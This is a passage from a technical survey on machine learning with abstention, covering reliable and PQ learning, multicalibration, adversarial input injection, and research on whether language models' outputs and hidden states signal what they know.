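That comparison is with the best agnostic method then known, which someone could still improve. The evidence is stronger for halfspaces, the rules behind linear classifiers, which classify a case as positive when a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. When each of d features follows an independent bell curve, agnostic learning takes time d^(O(1/ε²)), and results from cryptography and from restricted models of computation suggest that this is close to the best possible. *Reliable Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (Diakonikolas, Ren and Zarifis, 2024) gives a reliable learner that, for ε below α, takes time d^(O(log(1/α))) multiplied by a factor that does not depend on d. Here α is the share of cases on the rarer side of the best halfspace. If α is 20%, cutting ε from 10% to 1% multiplies the agnostic exponent by 100 but leaves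 the reliable learner's exponent of d unchanged, although the other factor grows.

The reliable learner is faster because it can trust one of the two labels. The best halfspace never wrongly classifies an example as yes, so every example labeled no lies on its no side, whereas a yes label may be noise. The algorithm averages products of the features of the examples labeled no. Someone who controlled the noise could make the simplest of these averages useless, but averages of products of about log(1/α) features must contain some information about the direction of the boundary. The algorithm uses this information to improve its guess step by step. It cannot check whether a step helped, so it repeats the whole procedure until at least one attempt has very likely ended near the right boundary. Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that any algorithm that works from such averages needs time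 of at least d^(Ω(log(1/α))).

An agnostic learner has to place the boundary inside the noisy region where it best balances one kind of error against another, while a reliable learner can abstain there. Learning with abstention is therefore harder than learning from clean labels but easier than finding the best rule for noisy ones.

### Calibration on every subgroup

Calibration over a whole population is easy, since assigning everyone the population's average probability achieves it. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) warn that a bank could assign every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average probability of repaying a loan. The predictions would be perfectly calibrated for the group, but the bank would refuse members who were almost certain to repay along with the rest.

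Their remedy, multicalibration, requires calibration within every group in a large collection C. A predictor is α-multicalibrated if, in each group and at each level of confidence v, the true frequency differs from v by at most α, apart from a few people in very small categories. Each group must make up at least a fraction γ of the population and be identifiable from the available data by a simple computation, such as checking a combination of four attributes.

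The last condition matters because we can always find groups in hindsight on which a forecast failed. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten days next winter an 80% chance of rain, and it rains on eight of them. The forecast was badly off for the two dry days, but nobody could have identified those days a year ahead.

In the example of the hundred birthdays, the flat version, which gives every date a confidence of 0.4, fails as soon as C includes the fifty well-known people, because 70% of their dates were right. The two-level version, which gives 0.7 for well-known people and 0.1 for obscure ones, passes that test but would fail if C also included well-known athletes and the system knew nearly all of their birthdays. If C included the set of all 40 right answers as well as the whole list, only a confidence of about 1 on the right dates and 0 on the wrong ones would pass. The more groups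 C includes, the closer multicalibration comes to perfect discrimination.

The basic algorithm starts with a confidence of 1/2 for everyone, finds a group and a confidence level where the average confidence is off by more than α, shifts the confidence of those people to match, and repeats. Each correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities by some minimum amount, so the algorithm makes at most on the order of 1/(α⁴γ) corrections, however many groups there are. The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

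Searching for a group that needs correcting takes the most computation. With 20 yes/no attributes, each of which a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore, there are 3²⁰ possible definitions, or about 3.5 billion, though many of these groups would be too small to matter. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22, so the learner needs few examples, but checking the groups one at a time takes billions of steps in every round.

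A faster search is possible exactly when the learner can solve a problem called weak agnostic learning. *Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights* (2021) gives the plainest definition. If some rule in the collection C matches noisy yes/no labels noticeably more than half the time, a weak agnostic learner must return a rule that also matches them more than half the time, though perhaps by a smaller margin. For example, if C contains a rule that is right 60% of the time, the learner might return one that is right 51% of the time. A group counts as a rule that labels its members yes and everyone else no.

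Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show how to achieve multicalibration with such a learner. The algorithm labels each person at a given confidence level with half the difference between the confidence and the outcome. For the flat version of the hundred birthdays, a right answer gets (0.4 − 1)/2 = −0.3 and a wrong one gets (0.4 − 0)/2 = +0.2. The labels add up to −7.5 over the fifty well-known people, with 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and to +7.5 over the fifty obscure people. Being well known therefore has a correlation of −0.15 with the labels, while an attribute unrelated to the system's knowledge, such as surname length, would have one near zero.

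Whenever a group in C is miscalibrated, membership in it correlates with these labels or with their negatives, so the weak learner has a pattern to find. The rule it returns may match no group in C, but shifting everyone's confidence in the direction the rule indicates still brings the predictions closer to the truth. When the weak learner finds nothing at any confidence level, no sufficiently large group is miscalibrated and the algorithm can stop.

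The conversion also works in the other direction. Suppose half of all labels are yes, but C contains an unidentified group, making up half of the population, in which 60% are yes. In the other half, 40% are yes. A constant confidence of 0.5 is calibrated overall but not within this group. Any multicalibrated predictor must average about 0.6 in the group, so its confidence must differ from 0.5 somewhere. Because it is calibrated, it differs in the right direction, so answering yes when the confidence is above 0.5 and no when it is below beats guessing. If the labels are lopsided or the group is tiny, a constant answer already beats guessing. In the general bound, if a rule in C is right 60% of the time and α is 0.005, the answers are guaranteed to be right at least 51.5% of the time, provided that γ is small.

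Multicalibration on C and weak agnostic learning of C are equally hard, up to polynomial factors, because a group on which a predictor is overconfident is also a pattern that would improve its predictions. Certifying that no such group exists therefore means certifying that C contains nothing more to learn. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case running time of any method grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups.

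If a multicalibrated predictor predicts the answers to yes/no questions, rounding its confidence turns it into answers, so being calibrated on every subgroup is as hard as learning those answers from the patterns in C. If it instead predicts whether a system has the right birthday, the same work produces a good detector of wrong dates but no new dates. Even for yes/no questions, the predictor only has to learn what C can express, so with a few dozen groups the simple search is fast however difficult the questions are.

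### Inputs unlike the training data

The work above assumes that new cases come from the same population as the examples. A program that learned to read lung scans before 2019 had no examples of COVID-19 to learn from, so its calibration on older scans is little evidence of how it would do on the new ones. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) introduced a model for this situation called PQ learning. The learner gets labeled examples from a distribution P and unlabeled test inputs from another distribution Q, which may be completely different. The model assumes that one rule in the collection labels inputs from both distributions correctly. The learner may reject any input.

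The guarantee limits the share of inputs from Q that the learner answers wrongly and the share of inputs from P that it rejects. It can't limit the share rejected from Q in general, because Q may consist entirely of inputs that the learner ought to reject. However, the rejection rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If 10% of test inputs are of a new kind and the rest resemble the training data, the distance is 0.1. A learner that rejects 2% of inputs from P then rejects at most 12% of the test inputs.

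The learner needs to see the test inputs because an adversary who finds a single error can repeat it. Suppose the true rule labels points yes inside an unknown interval on a line and no outside it, and all 1,000 training examples are labeled no. The interval might lie in any gap between neighboring examples. A single test input in a gap is unremarkable, since most new inputs from P would fall in gaps too. But if 300 test inputs fall in the same narrow gap, the learner has reason to reject them all.

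Rejectron, an algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues, extends this idea to any collection. It chooses a rule h that fits the training examples, then looks for another rule that agrees with h on all of them but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. If it finds one, it rejects the test inputs where the two rules disagree and searches again on the rest, stopping when it finds no such rule.

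Few errors remain when the search ends. The true rule also agrees with h on every training example, so if h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the remaining test inputs, the true rule would be the kind of rule Rejectron searches for, and the search would have continued. Rejections from P are rare because Rejectron never rejects a training example, and new inputs from P resemble the training examples. Unlike the unanimity strategy, which abstains at any disagreement, Rejectron allows disagreements that affect few test inputs.

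Each round of the search can reject up to about d/n of the inputs from P, where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of training examples and also of test inputs. There are at most 1/ε rounds, so rejections could reach d/(nε). Setting this equal to ε balances the two rates at about √(d/n). More precisely, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rejection rate on P is at most

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n,

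and the error rate on Q is at most 2ε*. With a VC dimension of 10, a million examples and δ at 5%, that allows 3.4% rejections and 6.8% errors. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some collections no learner can do better than a constant times √(d/n). When the test inputs resemble the training examples, ordinary learning achieves about d/n, so halving the error takes twice as many examples. In PQ learning it takes four times as many.

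A variant called URejectron chooses which inputs to reject without using any labels. It looks for pairs of rules that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. When the team trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower and upper case, URejectron rejected mostly capitals. A learner can therefore find the limits of its training data without knowing any of the answers. However, the search is harder without labels, and URejectron may reject inputs whose answers could have been determined from the labels.

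Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on noisy data, which amounts to agnostic learning. Kalai and Kanade proved that PQ learning needs only reliable learning, the problem from the noisy-label setting. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, trains a rule on the examples from P and separates the inputs it predicts as no from those it predicts as yes. Among the inputs predicted as no, it labels the test inputs yes and keeps the original labels of the training inputs, which are nearly all no. It then uses a reliable learner to find a rule that almost never wrongly predicts yes on this data. Such a rule selects test inputs but almost no training inputs. The algorithm rejects the inputs selected and repeats. If many of the remaining test inputs were wrongly predicted as no, the true rule would select them, so the reliable learner could still find a rule that selects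 test inputs. The algorithm treats the inputs predicted as yes the same way, with yes and no exchanged.

The reverse conversion uses the noisy examples labeled no as the training set and those labeled yes as unlabeled test inputs. A PQ learner then predicts no for the test inputs it cannot distinguish from the training set and rejects many of the others. Counting its rejections as yes gives a rule that rarely predicts yes wrongly and misses only a few more cases than the best such rule. Recognizing unfamiliar inputs and learning from one-sided noise are therefore the same computational problem, up to polynomial factors.

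PQ learning appears to be harder than learning from clean labels but easier than agnostic learning. The evidence that it is easier than agnostic learning comes from parities, rules that say whether the number of ones in a hidden set of positions is odd. Nobody knows an efficient way to learn parities from noisy labels, and some cryptographic systems rely on this problem being hard. For parities, a PQ learner only has to reject every input that is not a combination of training inputs, the same check Li and colleagues' traveler used to find which road costs were already settled. The evidence that PQ learning is harder than learning from clean labels comes from conjunctions, which are easy to learn from clean labels but, as in the spam example, apparently hard to learn reliably.

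The slow rate of √(d/n) also depends on how one counts rejections. In their paper on optimal abstention, which charges a fixed price for each one, Kalai and Kanade choose the rejections that minimize the worst loss over all rules consistent with the training examples. The learner can compute this worst case because it involves only the training examples and the test inputs, both of which it has. If an abstention costs α and an error costs 1, the average loss is at most

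α × (distance between P and Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

Suppose 10% of the test inputs are of a new kind and each abstention adds a loss of 0.2. The first term is 0.02, the loss the learner would have if someone pointed out the new inputs and it abstained on exactly those. With a VC dimension of 10 and a million examples, the second term is only about 0.0004. The PQ lower bound doesn't apply, because this setting doesn't separately limit how often the learner rejects inputs from P.

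### Inputs inserted by an adversary

Often the test inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner must respond to each before seeing the next. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) consider a stream of random inputs into which an adversary may insert any number of others. The labels are always correct. Every mistake counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only on the random inputs, and the learner is never told which inputs were random.

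This removes most of the difficulty caused by the opponent in the KWIK model, who could force over a million abstentions even for cut-offs on a line. Suppose that every number between 0 and 1 is a possible cut-off, and that the learner knows the distribution of the random inputs. Its examples again leave a gap that must contain the cut-off. For an input inside the gap, the learner gives the answer that, if correct, would leave the more probable part of the gap. If the answer is wrong, the less probable part remains, so each mistake at least halves the probability that a random input falls in the gap. After 20 mistakes, that probability is below one in a million. From then on, the learner abstains on any input in the gap, and over a million inputs it can expect less than one abstention that counts. Abstentions on the adversary's inputs are not penalized, however many of those inputs fall in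 the gap.

For a general collection with VC dimension d, Goel and colleagues replace the gap's probability with the probability that the remaining rules could label a small set of random inputs in every possible way. Over T inputs, their learner's mistakes and penalized abstentions total on the order of d² log T. In *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, Heinzler (2025) corrected inaccuracies in their arguments and extended the approach to cut-offs with noisy labels. In *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) lowered the number of mistakes to the order of d log T by using a weighted sum of these probabilities for sets of every size.

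All of these guarantees require the learner to know the distribution of the random inputs, though not their labels. Without that knowledge, Goel and colleagues kept the total near √T for collections with a VC dimension of 1. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) showed that learning without it is possible for every collection of finite VC dimension, if the adversary fixes its insertions in advance. They also proved that, for some collection with VC dimension 1, an adversary can force an average of at least T^μ/32 mistakes or T^(1−μ)/2 penalized abstentions, for any μ between 0 and 1. Over a billion inputs, with μ = 1/2, that means an average of at least 988 mistakes or about 15,800 penalized abstentions. For the same VC dimension, Blanchard and colleagues' learner, which knows the distribution, makes at most 72 mistakes and, on average, at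 most two penalized abstentions.

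## Signals of knowledge in language models, 2022 to 2025

The learners in these proofs decide when to abstain by comparing candidate rules with the examples. Nobody can write down the candidate rules for a language model, so researchers had to test whether such models contain usable information about their own limits. They looked first at the models' outputs, then at their hidden states, and eventually at the computational steps that lead a model to answer or decline.

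### Asking a model about its answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues studied four Anthropic base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so on a multiple-choice question with lettered options, the probability of "B" serves as the model's confidence in option B. On BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, the largest model was well calibrated in this format, and calibration improved with model size.

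The results depended heavily on the question format. When a model writes out its answer, the probability is spread over "Washington", "George Washington" and every other phrasing, so a low probability for one phrasing does not necessarily mean the model is unsure. When the team replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell because the models chose that option too rarely. The models were better at comparing the options than at recognizing that none of them was right.

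For open questions, the team used a measure called P(True). The model first writes an answer. A second prompt then repeats the question with that answer and asks the model to judge it by choosing between two lettered options, true and false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true". The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, supplying the last word of a passage, solving grade-school math problems and writing short computer programs.

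Without examples in the prompt, P(True) usually stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding twenty worked examples improved calibration much more than AUROC, so the examples seem to have mainly adjusted the scores' values rather than how well they separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, at least when answers were short. For example, if two of five attempts to name the third US president are Jefferson and the other three are all different names, the repetition is evidence for Jefferson.

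Answers with a P(True) above 50% were correct far more often than the rest, and their advantage over the model's overall accuracy grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that the ability to check answers was improving faster than the ability to produce them. They also found that answers written by smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. A model's own mistakes tend to be ones it rates as plausible, so using P(True) to decide when to abstain means applying it to the answers that are hardest to judge.

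### Predicting success before answering

The team's other measure, P(IK), for "I know", is predicted from the question alone, whereas P(True) requires a proposed answer. To train it, the team sampled 30 answers to each trivia question from the model. If 20 were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They then added an output to the model, computed from the hidden state at the end of the question, and trained the whole model to predict these labels.

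P(IK) therefore estimates the chance that a randomly drawn answer will be right, so it counts lucky guesses as knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with an example of this. A model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks a number at random.

The 52-billion-parameter model separated the questions it could usually answer from the others with these AUROCs:

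| Task | P(IK) trained on trivia only | P(IK) trained on every task except math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Math problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Training on trivia alone carried over very well to arithmetic but only slightly to the last-word task. Calibration carried over less well. P(IK) was well calibrated on trivia, but it was mostly too low on new tasks, and on the last-word task it was low for every question. A system that followed Chow's rule with a threshold of 75% would have abstained on nearly all of that task's questions, including the many it could answer. Training on four tasks corrected this, but on the math problems, which were not among the four, P(IK) went from too low to too high.

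P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although the model had been trained to predict it from questions alone. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. Hints for solving a math problem also raised P(IK), and correct hints raised it more than misleading ones.

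A high P(IK) might only mean that a question is easy for everyone. To test this, the team trained P(IK) on two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data, then looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions that only A could answer and 41% on those that only B could answer. Model B's average was 48% on the questions that only B could answer and 41% on those that only A could answer. P(IK) therefore contained some information about the particular model, but gaps of five and seven points are small given that only one model got each question right. On these questions, P(IK) mostly reflected something the two models shared, such as how obscure the subject was.

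### Before and after post-training

Almost all of this work was on base models, whereas the public uses models after post-training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared both versions of GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training.

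The training objectives suggest a reason. Suppose that among contexts a base model can't tell apart, a share p continue with the word "March", and the model gives that word the probability q. Counting only whether the word is "March", the average loss in pretraining is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is lowest when q equals p. If p is 0.4, the loss is 0.67 at q = 0.4 and 1.42 at q = 0.9, so overconfidence is expensive. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. Post-training often rewards good answers instead. If one answer has a 40% chance of earning a reward and every alternative has less, the way to earn the most is to give the first answer every time. The model's probability for it then climbs toward 100%, while its chance of being right stays at 40%.

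*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested this explanation on three versions of the open model Mistral 7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example conversations were both trained with proper losses. They were better calibrated than the third version, which also went through direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), the DPO version also had the worst calibration of those compared.

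*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* measured confidence in an answer's meaning, so "Washington" and "George Washington" counted as the same answer. By this measure, even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and size made little difference. Calibration can therefore come with very little capability. This is a modest result, since the flat version in the example of the hundred birthdays was also perfectly calibrated. Calibration could also break down when a model reasoned in writing before it answered. The proposed explanation is that calibration depends on the model's distribution of answers being settled before it starts to write, and it may not be settled if the model still needs to do the arithmetic.

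Rescaling a model's probabilities can correct some of the damage from post-training. Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, and found it badly overconfident. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. This method divides the logarithms of the probabilities by 2.5, converts them back to probabilities, and rescales these to add up to one, so that a 99% to 1% split between two options becomes 86% to 14%. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used base models to correct the confidence of post-trained ones, without any labeled answers. Using the small base model Gemma 3 12B reduced the average gap between GPT-4o's confidence and its accuracy from 21.2 to 7.0 percentage points. For a post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the gap fell from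 25.2 to 5.4 points on medical exam questions.

Post-training can also improve confidence estimates. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The post-trained versions had better calibration and a higher AUROC at every size tested, with all three confidence measures. The effect seems to depend on the training recipe, and differences between model generations can be just as large. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers that GPT-4 gave a probability of about 96% were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

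### How to train a probe

A model's output probabilities have to serve the choice of the next word, so they may leave out information that its hidden states contain. Researchers use probes to look for it. They put several thousand questions with known answers to a model, mark each response as right or wrong, and record the hidden state at a chosen layer and word position. In a model with about 7 billion parameters, this is typically a vector h of 4,096 numbers. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability:

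P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Training fits the probe's weights w and constant b to the labels and leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers use a second set of questions to choose the layer and position, and a third to measure AUROC. The separate sets matter because a probe with 4,097 adjustable numbers can memorize much of a small training set.

A probe can score well on new questions without detecting whether the model knows the answer. If a model is strong on films and weak on chemistry, a probe that only recognizes the topic will do better than chance. To guard against this, researchers can test the probe on topics or tasks left out of its training. They can also check whether the visible text predicts the errors equally well, a concern behind later work. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), for example, answers its title's question with "Mostly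 Not".

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a probe, a small neural network, to tell true sentences from false ones using a language model's hidden states. They collected 6,084 sentences on six topics, trained the probe on five topics, and tested it on the sixth. For most topics, they made the false sentences by swapping in a value from another row of a table, for example, giving hydrogen an atomic number of 34. The probe's average accuracy was 71% on hidden states from Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% on those from the newer LLaMA 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. When they gave OPT-6.7b a few labeled examples and asked it directly whether a sentence was true, it reached only about 54%.

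A probe on OPT's hidden states separated true sentences from false ones better than the model's written verdicts did. Its accuracy varied by topic, from 81% for cities to about 61% for animals. It is unclear whether the hidden states lacked a signal on the weaker topics or OPT didn't have the facts, in which case no probe could have found them. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* retested the method and disputed that it measures a model's beliefs. The probe also judges a finished sentence, as P(True) does, whereas a system that must decide whether to abstain before answering needs something closer to P(IK).

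### Reading knowledge from a name

*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) describes KEEN, a probe that uses less information than P(IK) because its input doesn't include a question. For example, the model reads "This document describes Napoleon", and KEEN averages the hidden states at the end of the name from three layers about three quarters of the way through the model. It uses this average to predict what share of common questions about Napoleon the model will answer correctly.

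The test covered 3,472 people, places and works, with about five questions on each, and six models of between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters, including GPT-2 XL, Pythia and LLaMA 2. The probe's predictions, made from the hidden state at the subject's name, had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with actual accuracy. The number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page, a measure of fame, had a correlation of at most 0.32. Squaring these correlations shows that the probe accounts for between a third and a half of the variation in accuracy, and fame for at most about a tenth. The hidden state therefore contains considerably more information than the subject's fame. The probe's scores were also lower for subjects on which Pythia 12B and Vicuna 13B, a chat model, hedged more often, so the models may rely on similar information when they decline to answer.

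Gottesman and Geva then changed what LLaMA 2 7B knew by fine-tuning it on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. On average, accuracy on the chosen subject rose by 0.16 and the probe's predicted accuracy rose by 0.18, though the probe had no further training. But fine-tuning also made the model less accurate on other subjects, and the probe's predictions often did not reflect the drop. For 85 such subjects, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 while predicted accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.49.

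The facts were still present in the model. When the researchers copied the hidden states of the name from an intermediate layer to just before the last layer, skipping the layers in between, average accuracy returned almost to its old level. The probe had measured what the model stored, including facts it could no longer produce. An abstention rule based on the probe's score would have let the model answer and get those facts wrong.

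KEEN also has a limitation that fine-tuning does not cause, which is that it gives only one score per name. It might estimate that a model will answer 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly, but that score does not show whether the model can name his military academy.

### Good on one task, poor on the next

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to judge whether individual answers were right. They used base and post-trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with ten datasets, and let the models answer in full sentences. Their main finding was that probes could judge an answer much better from the hidden state at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", than from the one at the end of the sentence, where earlier researchers had usually looked.

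For the post-trained Mistral 7B, they obtained these AUROCs on trivia, on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, and on math:

| Signal | Trivia | Pronouns | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest output score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe at the answer did best throughout. The probe at the end of the question worked before the model had written anything, and on trivia it did about as well as the output scores afterwards. On trivia and math, though, much of the signal appeared only after the model had answered.

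The probes transferred poorly between most tasks. Orgad and colleagues tested probes trained on each dataset on all the others, counting an AUROC of 0.35 as 0.65 because the probe's verdicts could be reversed. Most scores exceeded 0.5 under this generous scoring, but in most cases the output scores alone, which need no training, did about as well or better on the new tasks. Probes transferred mainly between tasks that required similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The team concluded that models have several separate signals, each tied to a skill, rather than the universal signal of truth that others had inferred from scores above 0.5.

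This agrees with the uneven transfer of P(IK) two years earlier, and it limits one way abstention might be easier than answering. A probe is quick to train if labeled answers from the same kind of task are available. For a new kind of question, it may need new labels, which a system also needs to learn the answers.

Orgad and colleagues also drew 30 answers to each trivia question to see what kinds of mistakes the models made. A probe of the hidden state could detect when a model gave more than ten different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90), but it was much worse at detecting consistent errors, where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (AUROC 0.59 to 0.67).

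In another experiment, the probe chose one of the 30 answers. This raised accuracy on all three tasks, by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions on which the model had no consistent preference for the right answer. A probe that judges several candidate answers well enough can be used to answer the question, as could a detector able to judge all 365 dates.

### Features for familiar names

A successful probe shows that information is present in a hidden state, but not that the model uses it. To find out, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the model's behavior changes. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) with Google's Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the main results on Llama 3.1 8B.

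The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's hidden state as the sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. Each direction, or feature, is either active or inactive on a given word, and many respond to something a person can recognize. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, called it unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and left out the rest. They then compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names.

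A few features were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones, whatever the type of name. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The "unknown" features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

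To test whether these features affect the model's responses, the team added a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state at the name and at the markers that end the user's message. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature had a smaller effect on refusals, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models, and the added vectors were large, about twice the length of the hidden state.

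The familiarity features came from autoencoders trained on the base model, which has no particular tendency to refuse questions. Google's post-training of Gemma 2 included examples of refusals meant to reduce hallucination, and it appears to have linked these existing features to refusal. This is encouraging for methods that train models to abstain. The features had less effect on what the model said about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, Gemma 2 2B leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names, and altering the features changed this only slightly.

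The same features also affect recall. Attention heads copy information from one word position to another, and some fetch facts from the position of a name. Those heads attend more to known names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names, so familiarity influences both whether the model declines to answer and whether it retrieves the fact.

### The default "can't answer" circuit

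*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how such features work together in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers built a more readable replacement for parts of the model, followed how features influence one another, and tested their account by altering features in the original model.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025) describes a test using Michael Batkin, a name that sounds made up. When the model continued plain text about which sport Batkin plays, it produced "Pickleball". When the assistant was asked the same thing as a question, it replied with an apology that it could find no record of such a person. The difference comes from a group of "can't answer" features, which are active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names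 strengthen them, and these name features also seem to be active by default for any name.

A familiar name such as "Michael Jordan" activates features associated with that person, which activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed them for Jordan, it sometimes gave replies that suggested uncertainty.

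A model can't store a list of all the names it hasn't seen, because there is no end to them. With refusal as the default, it only needs to recognize the names it has seen, and it declines to answer about any others.

The circuit misfired when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a member of the research team.

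Lindsey and colleagues' experiments suggest how this happened. Karpathy's name activated several of the "known" features, though less strongly than Jordan's had. These features suppressed the "can't answer" group, which committed the model to answering. The model couldn't confidently link any title to Karpathy, so it produced the most plausible-sounding one, a famous paper from his field. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became active again and the model declined. The model had answered because the name was familiar, and nothing in the circuit the researchers traced checked whether it also knew the title.

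That account rests on a few prompts, and the researchers chose their examples from cases where their method worked. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Only large alterations changed the output, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

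### Why familiarity is cheap and crude

Recognizing a name takes less information than recalling a fact about the person. Marking a name as familiar or unfamiliar takes one bit, while storing a birthday takes about 8.5. Recording which of twenty facts the model has about each person would take twenty bits per name, not counting the facts themselves.

Signals of familiarity also appear in earlier layers than factual recall. In Gemma 2 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found that the features that best separated known names from unknown ones were around layer 9, while two of the main attention heads that retrieve facts were in layers 18 and 20. Recognition thus takes fewer steps than recall, although this saves no computation in a model that runs all its layers for every word. Recognition also doesn't depend on what the user asks, so the same signal can be used for any question about the same person.

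That last property makes the test crude, because a model can know one fact about a person and not another. In the example of the hundred birthdays, the two-level version acts like a system that has only this test, since it only separates well-known people from obscure ones. If it answers only for the well-known people, it makes 15 errors, all misfires of the Karpathy kind, and it withholds five obscure birthdays that it would have got right.

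The test also doesn't show whether a fact the model recalls is correct. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, extended the experiments beyond English. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, yet altering the recognition features had the same effect as when the model gave the right city.

Catching such errors requires a signal about the particular answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, by comparing questions it answered correctly with questions it got wrong. They found a feature that was more active before wrong answers, measured at the end of the prompt, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to statements that something is undisclosed or under investigation. Wrong answers are presumably more common for unfamiliar names,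 so the feature may still predict errors partly by tracking familiarity.

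## Training models to abstain, 2023 to 2026

If a model already contains signals of what it knows, training might get it to act on them without teaching it new facts. Training is therefore the most direct test of whether abstention can improve separately from capability. Ideally, a trained model would still give all its right answers and decline every other question. Trained models still give some wrong answers, however, and they decline some questions they could have answered correctly, an error researchers call over-refusal.

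### Labels from the model's own answers

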